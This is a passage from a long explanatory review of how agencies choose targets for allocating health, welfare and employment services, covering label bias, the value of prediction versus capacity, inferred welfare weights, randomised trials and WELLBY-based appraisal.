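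Doctors corrected very little of the score's bias against Black patients. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people by ranking everyone on predicted chronic conditions, the share would have been 29.2%. Staff discretion was a weak safeguard against a bad score here, though agencies often describe it as one, perhaps because the score determined which patients the doctors were asked to consider.

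The health target is also a proxy. Doctors can only record conditions they have diagnosed, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. A count of diagnoses may therefore still understate their illness, though probably by less than spending does. The count also gives every condition the same weight.

### Label bias, and why more data can make it worse

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Label bias is a systematic difference between that record and the outcome that matters. Random errors, such as a hospital's billing system adding or subtracting a few dollars, are less of a problem because they average out over thousands of patients. But if less is spent on one group of patients than on another that is equally ill, adding more patients to the data does not remove the difference.

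*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding information to a model can make it worse when the target is biased, although developers usually assume that a model will ignore whatever is useless. In the paper's main example, courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch a larger share of them. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, the person is also less likely to offend in future. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for this person, and a court that reads the prediction as a forecast of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend than the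 other.

Their general result compares a simple model with one that has additional data. Both learn to predict the proxy, but the test is how well they predict the true outcome. Adding the data changes the average squared error by

V − 2C.

V is the extra variation in the proxy that the new data explain. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome, among people with the same inputs to the simple model. Suppose V is 10. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error, C is also 10, and the prediction error falls by 10. If the new data help predict the proxy much more than the true outcome, C might be 3, and the prediction error rises by 4. If C is zero or negative, the extra data always increase the prediction error.

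Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year and selected more Black patients. The removed inputs included race, which the commercial algorithm had never used, so the manufacturer might have gained less from the same change.

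C is hard to determine because it depends on the true outcome, which the agency usually has not recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small sample of people. Even if the sample is too small to train a model on, it can help developers decide which inputs to leave out. A welfare agency could do this by surveying a few thousand recipients.

### Later work on biased targets

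Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, set out a condition for a proxy that results from the outcome of interest, as spending results from illness. Among people with the same true outcome, the proxy should not depend on group. Spending fails this condition because it differs between equally ill Black and white patients. Benefit payments fail it when one group of eligible people, such as migrants in New Zealand, claims less often than others.

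They also warn that a common remedy for unfair models can introduce unfairness if the target is biased. When a model predicts less accurately for one group, developers may add group membership as an input or train a separate model for each group. But a cost model that includes race can learn that Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, and it will then rank them lower.

Coston proposed testing whether an algorithm predicts permitted outcomes better than a forbidden one such as race. This test cannot settle whether a target is biased. An algorithm can fail because the test missed a difference that exists, and one that passes may still have label bias. The hospital's algorithm may well have predicted illness better than it predicted race, but it still understated how ill Black patients were.

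Researchers now audit language models for similar faults. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) lists earlier studies that found racial or demographic bias in models' medical answers, clinical recommendations and radiology reports. Its own experiments, on medical allocation, measure how far a model's probabilities move during a conversation after it has made a recommendation, and compare this with the model's answers to separate, one-off questions. The model's behaviour depends on how the researchers set up the question. These systems are harder to audit than the hospital's algorithm because nobody has written down a target for the allocation, so an auditor has no target to replace and has to infer the priorities from the model's choices.

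### Better prediction or more places

An agency that has chosen a target still has to decide how much to spend on predicting it. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied this question with German unemployment records in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. Their planner wants to find the people in greatest present need, even if others would gain more from help, whereas Perdomo's earlier model used expected gains as the target.

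Let β be the share of people who count as worst off, and α the share whom the agency can screen, meaning examine more closely with a view to offering support. The value of the system is

V = the probability that the agency screens a person, given that the person is among the worst off.

If 1,000 people are worst off and the agency screens 400 of them, V is 0.4. Screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm except that it uses up a place.

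The agency can raise V by adding places or by raising R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain. As in Perdomo's model, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues divide the gain from slightly more places by the gain from slightly better prediction, and call the result the prediction-access ratio.

In the simplest version of the model, outcomes and errors both follow a bell curve. Suppose 15% of people are worst off, the agency can screen 15%, and R² is 0.15. The formula implies it will find about 32% of the worst-off. Raising R² to 0.20 increases this to about 35%, while raising capacity to 20% increases it to about 40%. The extra capacity therefore raises the share found by more than twice as much as the better predictions do.

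Adding places is still a better use of money than improving predictions over most of the range in which real programmes operate, and the advantage is very large when places are extremely scarce. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues identify two exceptions. One is an agency whose predictions are almost worthless, because even a crude model is a big improvement on choosing at random. The other is an agency with nearly perfect predictions and just enough places for everyone in need, which can use better predictions to correct its few remaining mistakes.

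The German data cover 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model to predict how long a spell would last, using spells from 2010 and 2011, and tested it on spells from 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment. The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

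Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of those who became long-term unemployed, and screening 25% found 56%. Both shares are more than twice what random selection would find. But finding three-quarters of them required screening about 40% of all jobseekers, far more than the 15% who were at risk. As in the theoretical model, adding places generally helped more than a similar improvement in R².

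They also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on a sheet of paper. The share of high-risk jobseekers it found was 1% to 8% lower, depending on the number of places. A caseworker could explain the tree to a client, and the agency could make up the loss by screening a few more people.

The ratio alone does not settle the matter, because a point of capacity means paying more staff every year, while a better model may be mostly a one-off expense. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave that comparison to each agency. They also take the target as given. Length of unemployment is only a rough measure of who is worst off. Someone out of work for five months with no savings may be worse off than someone out of work for 13 months whose partner earns a good salary. If the target is biased, an agency using a model with a higher R² could even find fewer of the people in hardship.

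### Inferring welfare weights from a Mexican cash programme

Agencies rarely publish the welfare weights behind a ranking. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, infer them from the ranking itself. They estimate how much each household stood to gain, then calculate what a planner would have to value to rank the households in that order.

Among the four invented applicants from earlier, ranking by forecast cost gave A a place ahead of D, though A would gain 0.2 WELLBYs and D 1.2. Leaving savings aside, a planner could justify that choice only by giving a point of A's wellbeing at least six times the weight of a point of D's.

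Björkegren and colleagues applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor Mexican families in 1997. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and depended on children attending school or the family making regular visits to a doctor. Officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, housing, family structure and other characteristics. They randomly assigned 320 villages to start the programme in 1998 and another 186 to start in 2000, so researchers could measure its effects.

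They first used this trial to estimate the programme's effect on each type of household. On average, the programme raised consumption per person by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, with almost no effect on missed school days. Some households gained much more than others, and indigenous households had especially large gains in consumption.

They then assumed that the value of serving a household, as implied by the policy, was

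ω × (b₁ × change in log consumption + b₂ × change in sick days + b₃ × change in missed school days + a).

Here ω is the household's welfare weight, each b is the value of an outcome, and a is the value of giving a household the money regardless of the outcomes. If one household ranks above another, its total should be higher, apart from random error. The 7,767 households in the sample give a very large number of these comparisons. The last step is to find the values of ω and b, relative to a, that make the observed ranking most likely.

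This method works only if some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not the weight the policy gives that household. Otherwise, a high rank could reflect either a large gain or a large weight. Björkegren and colleagues assume that fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, meet this condition. Two households that differ only in such details would then have the same welfare weight, so any difference in their ranks would show how much expected gains affected the ranking.

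The results in the table are logarithms. A positive figure means higher priority or a larger weight, and zero means the characteristic made no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Welfare weight implied in 1999 | Welfare weight implied in 2003 | Weight stated by residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
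| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the household head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than others. With consumption measured in logarithms, this was because they benefited more. Their implied welfare weight was negative, meaning that the ranking counted a gain to an indigenous household about 16% less than the same gain to a similar non-indigenous household. With equal weights, they would have ranked even higher. The negative sign is uncertain, because it becomes positive when Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in pesos, or when they use only a household's eligibility instead of its full rank. In all of these checks, the ranking makes any preference for indigenous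 households look much larger than it is.

The policy favoured poorer, larger and less educated households. A gain to a household whose head had finished middle school counted about half as much as the same gain to one whose head had not. Residents also wanted to favour these groups, but they put much less weight on education and wanted to give indigenous households slightly more weight. After the government changed the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households was close to what residents wanted.

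PROGRESA's official documents emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty. But of the estimated value the policy placed on serving a household, about 45% came from higher consumption, about 55% from the transfer itself, and less than 1% from health and schooling. Parents choose how to spend the money, so the method detects only where the policy valued an outcome differently from parents. A value near zero may therefore mean that the policy and parents valued health and schooling similarly, not that officials were indifferent to them.

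Björkegren and colleagues also calculated how households would have been ranked if the 1999 welfare weights were kept but only one outcome counted. Counting only consumption would have given even more priority to indigenous and poor households. Richer and smaller households would have gained priority if only schooling counted, and average missed school days would have fallen from 0.169 to 0.146 a month per child. The average outcomes change little partly because about 86% of the sample was eligible under the actual score, so a new ranking could add or remove only a few households.

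VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) calls its method a "value audit" and suggests that campaigners could run one without officials' permission. Campaigners would still need good estimates of who gains, which are easiest to get from a randomised pilot.

Officials can also fairly object that such an audit infers the weights as if the planner knew the programme's effects, when the designers of the 1999 score did not have the trial's results. If they expected every household to gain equally, their ranking reflects a mistaken belief about how much indigenous households would gain, not a low regard for them. Björkegren and colleagues accept this, and argue that officials who dislike the implied weights can change the ranking.

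### Who would be chosen, and who would be better off

Re-analysis is a very good way to find out whom a different target would select. Researchers need only the records and a new score, and they don't have to change the service anyone receives. The hospital audit is strong evidence that a health target would give priority to more Black patients and to sicker patients.

The audit is much weaker evidence that patients as a whole would be healthier under a different target. Health systems assume that people with the greatest needs gain the most from care management, but the audit did not test this. A patient with three chronic conditions who could need emergency care after missing one prescription may gain more than a patient with five who already sees several specialists. The German study has a similar limit, because it counts finding a jobseeker who will be out of work for a long time as a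 success, whatever the agency then does to help.

The Mexican study can go further because it uses a randomised trial, but its forecasts for other rankings assume that a household's gain does not depend on who else receives money. Families in PROGRESA shared some of the money they received with neighbours, mostly through gifts and loans. Researchers can use the trial to estimate the average effect of this sharing, but not to tell whether that effect would change if different families were chosen.

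No one ran a trial of this kind with the hospital's patients. To find out whether the sicker patients would gain more than the people they displaced, researchers would have to offer care management to some members of each group at random and follow everyone in both groups.

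## Controlled experiments: serving the costliest, the neediest or those who gain most

Researchers have run randomised trials of similar services elsewhere, mostly for people with high costs or a high predicted risk. The best-known service made no measurable difference to hospital use, although its patients' admissions fell sharply after they joined.

### Why costs fall without any help

Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-five chance of a hospital stay in any six months, and luck alone determines who has one. About 200 will have a stay in the first six months. If an agency enrols those 200 in a programme that has no effect, about 40 of them will have a stay in the next six months. A manager who compares the two periods will report a fall of 80%.

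This is regression to the mean. When an agency selects people because some measurement was unusually high, their next measurement tends to be lower. In the simplest case, where the average and the spread of costs stay the same, a person's expected cost in the next period is

μ + ρ(x − μ).

Here x is the person's cost now, μ is the average cost, and ρ is the correlation between one period's costs and the next. If the average is $5,000 and ρ is 0.4, someone who cost $105,000 this year will cost about $45,000 next year even without help. The fall in dollars is largest for the most expensive people, so a programme that enrols them will look especially effective.

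A good forecast of future cost already allows for the tendency of unusually high costs to fall, so an agency that ranks people by forecast will pick fewer whose costs were high only by chance. But it still needs a comparison group to measure the service's effect. If it compares people's costs with their past costs, it will credit the service with falls that the forecast predicted anyway. If it compares their costs with the forecast, it will mistake any error in the forecast for an effect of the service.

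In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated groups regress toward the mean by about the same amount, so the difference between them shows the effect of the service. A trial among high-cost people can therefore show that the service does nothing for them, but not whether people ranked lower would gain more, because none of them took part.

### Frequent hospital users in Camden

The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in New Jersey, looked for patients who kept returning to hospital and sent a team to help them after discharge. After a New Yorker article made the programme famous in 2011, the federal government funded versions of it in other cities. The evidence at the time was a before-and-after analysis of 36 patients and a comparison of 149 patients at the new sites with similar people who had not taken part.

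Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested the original programme in a randomised trial. Eligible patients had at least two chronic conditions, another hospital admission in the previous six months, and at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness or drug use. People who met the programme's criteria made up less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

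Between June 2014 and September 2017, recruiters enrolled 800 patients and assigned about half to the programme and half to usual care. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited the first group at home, went with them to doctors' appointments and helped them apply for benefits. Patients received 7.6 home visits on average and typically stayed in the programme for three months.

| In the 180 days after discharge | Programme | Usual care |
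|---|---|---|
| Readmitted at least once | 62.3% | 61.7% |
| Readmissions per patient | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Days in hospital | 9.36 | 9.95 |
| Payments to hospitals per patient | $18,130 | $17,650 |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence against a fall in the readmission rate of more than about six percentage points, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

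A before-and-after comparison of the same patients would have shown a 38-point fall in the share admitted to hospital. A hospital stay in the six months before enrolment was a condition of entry, so the share started at 100%. It fell to about 62% with or without the programme. Using the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the starting point would instead have shown a 29-point rise.

Finkelstein and colleagues think targeting the costliest patients may be part of the problem. Many patients who are expensive now will not be expensive later, and those who remain expensive may have few preventable hospital stays. The patients were also hard to help quickly. Staff aimed to visit each patient within five days of discharge and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28%. Some patients had no phone or stable home, and doctors had few free appointments.

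Readmissions fell by 15% to 45% in earlier trials of care after discharge. Those trials mostly involved older patients who had used hospitals about half as much. This suggests that the heaviest users are harder to help, although the services also differed.

The programme did raise the share of patients who received food assistance, by 4.6 percentage points after adjustment. This increase would be a cost under a fiscal target but probably a gain under a wellbeing target. The researchers did not measure whether patients felt better or found life easier, so they could have missed such benefits.

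The Camden Coalition responded that its patients were younger and had more complex problems than those in earlier trials, and that the sample was too small to show whether particular groups had benefited. A team that included Coalition staff later re-analysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) and found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates 30 and 90 days after discharge.

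This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the trial randomized who was offered care but not how much of it they took up. Someone with a phone and a stable home is easier to visit and may also be less likely to return to hospital. If the finding is right, the Coalition could rank patients by how likely they are to take part, but that would probably give homeless patients lower priority.

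Other trials have had better results with high-risk patients. *Applying the Integrated Practice Unit Concept to a Modified Virtual Ward Model* tested a virtual ward, in which a team provides hospital-style care at home. Treated patients averaged 1.05 readmissions within 180 days, compared with 1.46 in the control group. In *Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults*, the readmission rate over 180 days was 53% lower among people who received the service. That figure is based on very few readmitted patients, 18 in the control group and 11 in the treated group. The patients in this trial were also much less extreme cases than Camden's, since about one in ten people in the control group went back to hospital within 180 days, compared with six in ten in Camden.

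A newer Dutch trial allows for regression to the mean. According to its protocol, *Hotspotters Project*, researchers will follow heavy users of health care for two to eight months before a year of personalised support begins, to see how far costs fall in that time. They expect some spending to move from medical to social services. A hospital that counted only its own costs would then record a saving, even though another agency was paying for some of the care.

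### Risk scores in Welsh general practice

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of PRISM, software that uses 37 variables to estimate each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The trial tested what happened when family doctors in south Wales could see their patients ranked by this risk and decide how to use the ranking. It covered 32 practices and 230,099 patients.

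All the practices began without the software, and groups of them received it in random order. This design, called a stepped wedge, lets researchers compare practices that have the software with those still waiting, and compare each practice before and after it received the software.

Doctors received two hours of training but no set instructions for treating high-risk patients. The Welsh government was also paying practices to focus on these patients. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* reports that, to be paid, each practice had to list the 5% of patients at greatest risk, review a tenth of them, prepare care plans and hold at least four meetings a year. Practices started this work only when they received the software, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the payments.

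| Outcome per patient | Change after PRISM |
|---|---|
| Emergency hospital admissions | +1% |
| Emergency department visits | +3% |
| Outpatient visits | +5% |
| Time in hospital | +3% |
| Annual cost to the health service | +£76 |

The software itself cost only 11p per patient in the first year, and its predictions were about as accurate as those of similar tools. Given one patient who later had an emergency admission and one who did not, it ranked the first higher about 75% of the time. The trial therefore suggests that a ranking should not be judged by its accuracy.

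Snooks and colleagues suggest that the lists drew doctors' attention to needs they had missed and made them more willing to send people to hospital. If so, some of the extra spending may have been worthwhile. But the cost figures do not fit this explanation well, because almost nine-tenths of the increase came from patients in the bottom 95% of risk, and doctors had to review only the top 0.5%. Each practice also started without the software and got it later, so part of the increase may be a trend over time that the statistical adjustment did not fully remove.

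The results for the highest-risk patients also depend on how they are calculated. These patients' average number of emergency admissions fell slightly after adjustment, but rose when the researchers used a logarithmic scale to limit the influence of extreme cases.

Unlike the Camden trial, this one included questions about quality of life. Across 2,362 questionnaires, a combined score was 0.638 both with and without PRISM, and satisfaction with care was slightly lower with it. Physical health scores rose by 1.5 points, but they are hard to trust. Higher scores are supposed to mean better health, yet with PRISM in use, patients in the highest-risk group (average age 70) scored 46, while those in the lowest-risk group (average age 37) scored 34.

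England had already adopted a similar policy on a much larger scale. It committed £480 million between 2014 and 2017 to a scheme in which practices identified and managed high-risk patients. More than 95% of practices took part, but the planned national evaluation never happened.

### Time off benefit in New Zealand

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development judged its trials by how long people spent on a benefit. Between October 2012 and July 2013, it tested two of the services it later used in its weekly matching procedure. The Office of the Auditor-General reports that after 32 weeks, clients in work-focused case management had spent 13 fewer days on a benefit than clients in general case management, a reduction of 5.3%. Work-search support reduced the time by nine days. Neither service made people less likely to return to a benefit.

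A separate analysis covered sole parents who had to look for part-time work. Work-focused case management reduced their time on a benefit by 13 days after 44 weeks, and the ministry then added 18,000 sole parents to the service.

This result was a reason to expect savings, but it did not show that sole parents responded better than other people, because clients as a whole had taken 12 weeks less to reach the same 13 days. The case for giving sole parents priority therefore still depended heavily on their high forecast cost. The ministry also used "amenability scores" to identify the clients for whom each service worked best. These scores came closer to measuring expected gain, although the gain was still time off benefit.

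The ministry expected work-focused case management to recover its cost in 12 to 18 months, counting only the ministry's own savings. Later national results still favoured the service, but only nine of 90 service centres had a statistically significant improvement. The service may still have helped at the other centres, because a single centre has too few clients to detect a small effect. The results were worse for a version of the service for people with a health condition or disability, which had no positive effect at nine of its 23 sites.

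The Office of the Auditor-General considered the ministry's method robust. It describes control groups but does not say that the ministry assigned people to them at random. If the people who received the service were readier to work than the control group, that difference would account for some of the 13 days.

The ministry did use random assignment in two later trials. The Ministry of Social Development's *Effectiveness of contracted case management services* (2018) compares case management by outside contractors with the ministry's own. One trial was for sole parents whose youngest child was at least 14, and the other was for people with depression or a stress-related condition. Everyone had agreed to take part, and the trials assigned two people to a contractor for each one who stayed with the ministry.

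| | Sole parents | Depression or stress |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 3,150 | 2,663 |
| Contractors' clients expected to spend 12 months in work | 42% | 40% |
| Contractors' clients who did | 15% | 12% |
| Extra time off benefit | 4 to 6 days, not statistically significant | About zero |

Nearly half of the contractors' clients left early, many because they did not take part, could not be reached or no longer suited the service. The final results did not support an interim report's suggestion that the service for sole parents might work. The ministry replaced the mental health service in 2016 and stopped funding the one for sole parents in 2017.

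In these trials, paying contractors to provide case management brought no clear improvement in time spent off benefit. People in the control groups could still receive case management from the ministry, so the trials do not show that it is useless.

The trials also cannot show whether anyone's life improved. The ministry used time off benefit as a proxy for employment and did not compare the two groups' mental health. Someone who recovered from depression with a contractor's help but stayed on a benefit would have appeared to gain nothing from the service.

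### The poorest or those who gain most

To compare targets directly, researchers need a trial that includes many kinds of people. They can then estimate the effect on those each target would have selected. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues did this with a cash programme in rural western Kenya in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025).

In the experiment described in a 2022 draft by Haushofer and colleagues, the charity GiveDirectly offered about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in villages chosen at random from the 653 in the study. Researchers interviewed people between nine and 31 months after payments were due to start. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, including those that did not receive the money.

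They trained one model to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money, and another to predict how much the money would raise the household's total consumption. Both models used 16 facts that a welfare agency might hold, such as household size, employment and major assets. The researchers predicted each household's results using models trained on other households, then compared the poorest half with the half that gained most.

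Only 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half that gained most, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Adjusted for Kenyan prices, the money raised consumption by $405 per household in the half that gained most, but by only $247 in the poorest half.

The main reason is household size. The poorest households had three members on average, and in more than a third of them the person interviewed was a widow. The households that gained most had six members. Dividing the gains by these averages gives about $83 a person in the poorest half and $67 in the other group. The larger total therefore comes from more people sharing each payment. If the programme paid per person instead of per household, the ranking might change.

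The next step was to ask how strongly a planner would have to favour the poor before need mattered more than gain. Haushofer and colleagues gave a person who consumes y dollars a wellbeing of

(1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α.

When α is zero, every dollar counts equally. As α rises, a dollar counts for more when it goes to someone poorer. The table describes a planner who can pay half the households. The weights in the second column come from the formula, and the shares come from the published study.

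| α | Weight on a dollar for someone who consumes $400 less | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half with the largest gains chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | About 400 | 96% | 29% |

Researchers at a laboratory in Nairobi had earlier estimated α at about 0.001. At that value, the planner still chooses more of the households that gain most than of the poorest, but it includes over half of the poorest. Need starts to matter more than gains somewhere between 0.001 and 0.0075. With another common formula, this happens when a dollar is worth somewhere between four and 16 times as much to a person who consumes half as much.

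Haushofer and colleagues conclude that ranking by need alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". The figures support this conclusion for a planner who would choose almost nobody outside the poorest half. They also show that ordinary concern for the poor is enough to reject ranking by gain alone.

The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured. On a food security index, which included questions about problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained about as much as the half predicted to gain most. An agency that mainly wanted to reduce hunger would therefore have little reason to pass over the poorest.

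Ranking by gain can also deepen existing inequalities. Haushofer and colleagues point out that widows and other marginalised people may gain less from cash because they have fewer opportunities to use it well. They suggest that a government could give cash to those who gain most from it while removing the barriers that hold others back. This is sensible if the government does both, but if it only gives out the cash, the people with the fewest opportunities miss out.

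The programme had large effects beyond the households it paid, raising local economic activity by an estimated $2.50 for each dollar transferred. Like the Mexican study of PROGRESA, however, this study cannot show whether choosing different recipients would change the effects on their neighbours.

### Finding out who gains

An agency that picks the people with the highest predicted gains will also tend to pick those whose gains it has overestimated, because of regression to the mean. In the 2022 draft, Haushofer and colleagues tried ordinary regression as an alternative to their preferred method. The predicted gains for the households it chose were more than twice the actual gains, and those households gained about 20% less than the ones chosen by the preferred method.

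Sharma and Wilder found a similar obstacle when they compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by treatment effect. Real datasets often contained too little information to show who would benefit most. Ranking by risk usually did better than choosing people at random, which helps to explain why agencies use it. But when Sharma and Wilder simulated more accurate estimates of treatment effects, ranking by those effects did better unless the planner had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people. An agency with poor data may therefore be right to rank by risk for now, but it has good reason to collect better data.

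An agency can run a trial while still favouring people with greater needs. Wilder and Welle worked with Allegheny County on ways to do this in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024). In the simplest version, the agency gives people with higher need scores a better chance of a place, but leaves others some chance.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 places, and half of them have high needs. A strict ranking by need gives every place to the high-need group, which leaves nobody in that group untreated for comparison. An even lottery gives that group 250 places. If the agency gives each high-need person an 80% chance and everyone else a 20% chance, the high-need group gets about 400 places, and both groups contain treated and untreated people.

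The analyst can then estimate the average effect by taking the mean, over all applicants, of

TY/p − (1 − T)Y/(1 − p).

T is 1 for someone who got a place and 0 for someone who did not, Y is the person's outcome, and p is their chance of getting a place. Dividing by these chances corrects for high-need people being more likely to be treated. The estimate is less precise than one from an even lottery, and if outcomes vary equally in every group, the agency needs about 1.6 times as many people to reach the same precision.

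Wilder and Welle found better compromises by choosing each person's chance of selection more carefully. On the county's data, their designs often achieved 90% of the best possible performance in reaching high-need people, while needing no more than twice the sample of an ordinary trial to estimate the average effect. Learning who gains most would take considerably more data.

Under this approach, about 100 high-need people in the example still miss out on places they would have had under a strict ranking. That is easier to justify when the agency does not yet know whether the service works. What the agency learns depends on the outcome it records. If the county tracked only jail bookings, it would learn whether a service kept people out of jail, but not whether they thought their lives had improved.

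## Survey research: can one wellbeing question serve as a target?

The simplest way to find out whether people think their lives have improved is to ask them. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks more than 300,000 adults a year how satisfied they are with their lives. If their answers measure wellbeing well enough, an agency could rank people by life satisfaction, or by how much a service would raise it, instead of by forecast cost.

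For much of the twentieth century, economists would have dismissed the idea of using a wellbeing question as a target. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes how they came to think of utility as preferences rather than happiness, and effectively gave up on comparing people's feelings. Interest returned in the 1970s, and the British government now has an official monetary value for a point of life satisfaction.

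### Why one question appeals

People who answer the question weigh the different parts of their lives themselves. Someone with a bad back, a small pension and a close family combines these into one number, so nobody in government has to decide how much a bad back counts relative to loneliness, as they would with an index of several areas of life. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains that many analysts prefer life satisfaction to questions about momentary mood because it combines people's emotions with a judgement of how their life compares with their hopes and with other people's lives. Frijters and Krekel (2022), two economists whose slides the New Zealand Treasury published, go further and say that the measure captures almost everything important to people. They point out that health measures miss joy and status.

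The question also measures how events affected people, rather than how they expected to be affected. HM Treasury cites a study of flooding among a water company's customers. Analysts valued sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property when they used the life satisfaction of people who had been flooded, and at about £101,500 when they asked customers how much they valued a lower risk of it. The difference may be partly because the surveys described a hypothetical risk, but people also often misjudge how an event will affect them.

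A common unit lets an official compare services as different as a support programme, a group activity, a housing repair and a bus route. In one of HM Treasury's invented examples, eight weeks of support costs £2,000 a person and raises life satisfaction by 0.8 points, fading to 0.6 after a year. The average gain over the year is 0.63 points, so each WELLBY costs about £3,200. A group activity costs £550 a person for an average gain of 0.55 points, or £1,000 per WELLBY.

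### The price of a WELLBY

To put a monetary value on wellbeing, HM Treasury multiplies the change in life satisfaction by the number of years it lasts and by £13,000. If a trial finds that a service raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £5,200 for each participant, or £2,600 a year.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower figure is meant to fit the value that the government already places on a year of good health. Frijters and Krekel explain that a very healthy person typically scores about 8 for life satisfaction, and people are indifferent between living and not living at about 2 (the Treasury uses 1), so a healthy year is worth six or seven WELLBYs. The upper figure comes from academic estimates of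 what people would pay for a gain in life satisfaction.

Other methods give very different prices. *Cost-Effectiveness and Policy Choice*, a chapter in Layard and De Neve's textbook on wellbeing, calculates that if satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at a commonly estimated rate, a healthy year at 7.5 points is worth $750,000 in England, or $100,000 per WELLBY. But England's health service usually pays no more than about $40,000 for such a year, or roughly $5,300 per WELLBY.

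In the earlier example of four applicants for two places, the planner would serve A and B if the price were set at $5,300, B and C if it were set at the Treasury's figure, and C and D if it were set at $100,000. People have seriously defended all three prices.

Even so, the Treasury's method counts large benefits that a fiscal target leaves out. HM Treasury gives the example of a hypothetical youth programme that gets some participants into minimum-wage jobs paying £17,056 a year. Each worker loses £6,600 of Universal Credit, which the government saves, and is £10,456 better off. Being in work also raises life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of the income, which HM Treasury values at £5,980. The fiscal saving is 29% of the total benefit of £23,036. When HM Treasury gives extra weight to income for poor people, the share falls to 18%.

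The 2021 guidance is still in use. The government revised its main appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), in February 2026. In June an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update the wellbeing guidance too. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that she pointed to the existing document and said the new manual reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing.

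### Ranking policies by wellbeing per pound

Layard and De Neve's chapter gives a simple rule for spending a fixed budget. Officials estimate the WELLBYs each policy will produce per dollar of net cost, fund the best policy first, and work down the list until the money runs out.

Researchers at the London School of Economics applied a version of this rule to British policies in 2024. They converted wellbeing gains into money and divided them by the cost to the government after later savings. The ratio has the same form as the marginal value of public funds, but measured satisfaction often replaces willingness to pay. The figures below come from LSE's *Public spending must be justified by its wellbeing-to-cost ratio* (2024) and an article by Frayman, Krekel and colleagues, who also wrote the report.

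| Policy | Benefit per £1 of net cost |
|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | No net cost |
| Apprenticeships | £14 |
| More police officers | Over £10 |
| Average road scheme | £3 |
| Employment support for people with severe mental illness | £1.70 |
| Lower Thames Crossing, a proposed road link | £1.50 |
| London to Birmingham railway | £1.20 |
| Winter fuel allowance | £1 |

People who need therapy come first under either objective. Layard writes in *A waste of taxpayers' money* that expanding the health service's Talking Therapies programme would more than pay for itself within two years, because patients return to work. Social Care Today's *LSE report on value-for-money in well-being* (2024) reports the same of therapy for alcohol and drug dependence, gambling, psychosis and several other conditions. Employment support for people with moderate mental illness also pays for itself, within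 five years.

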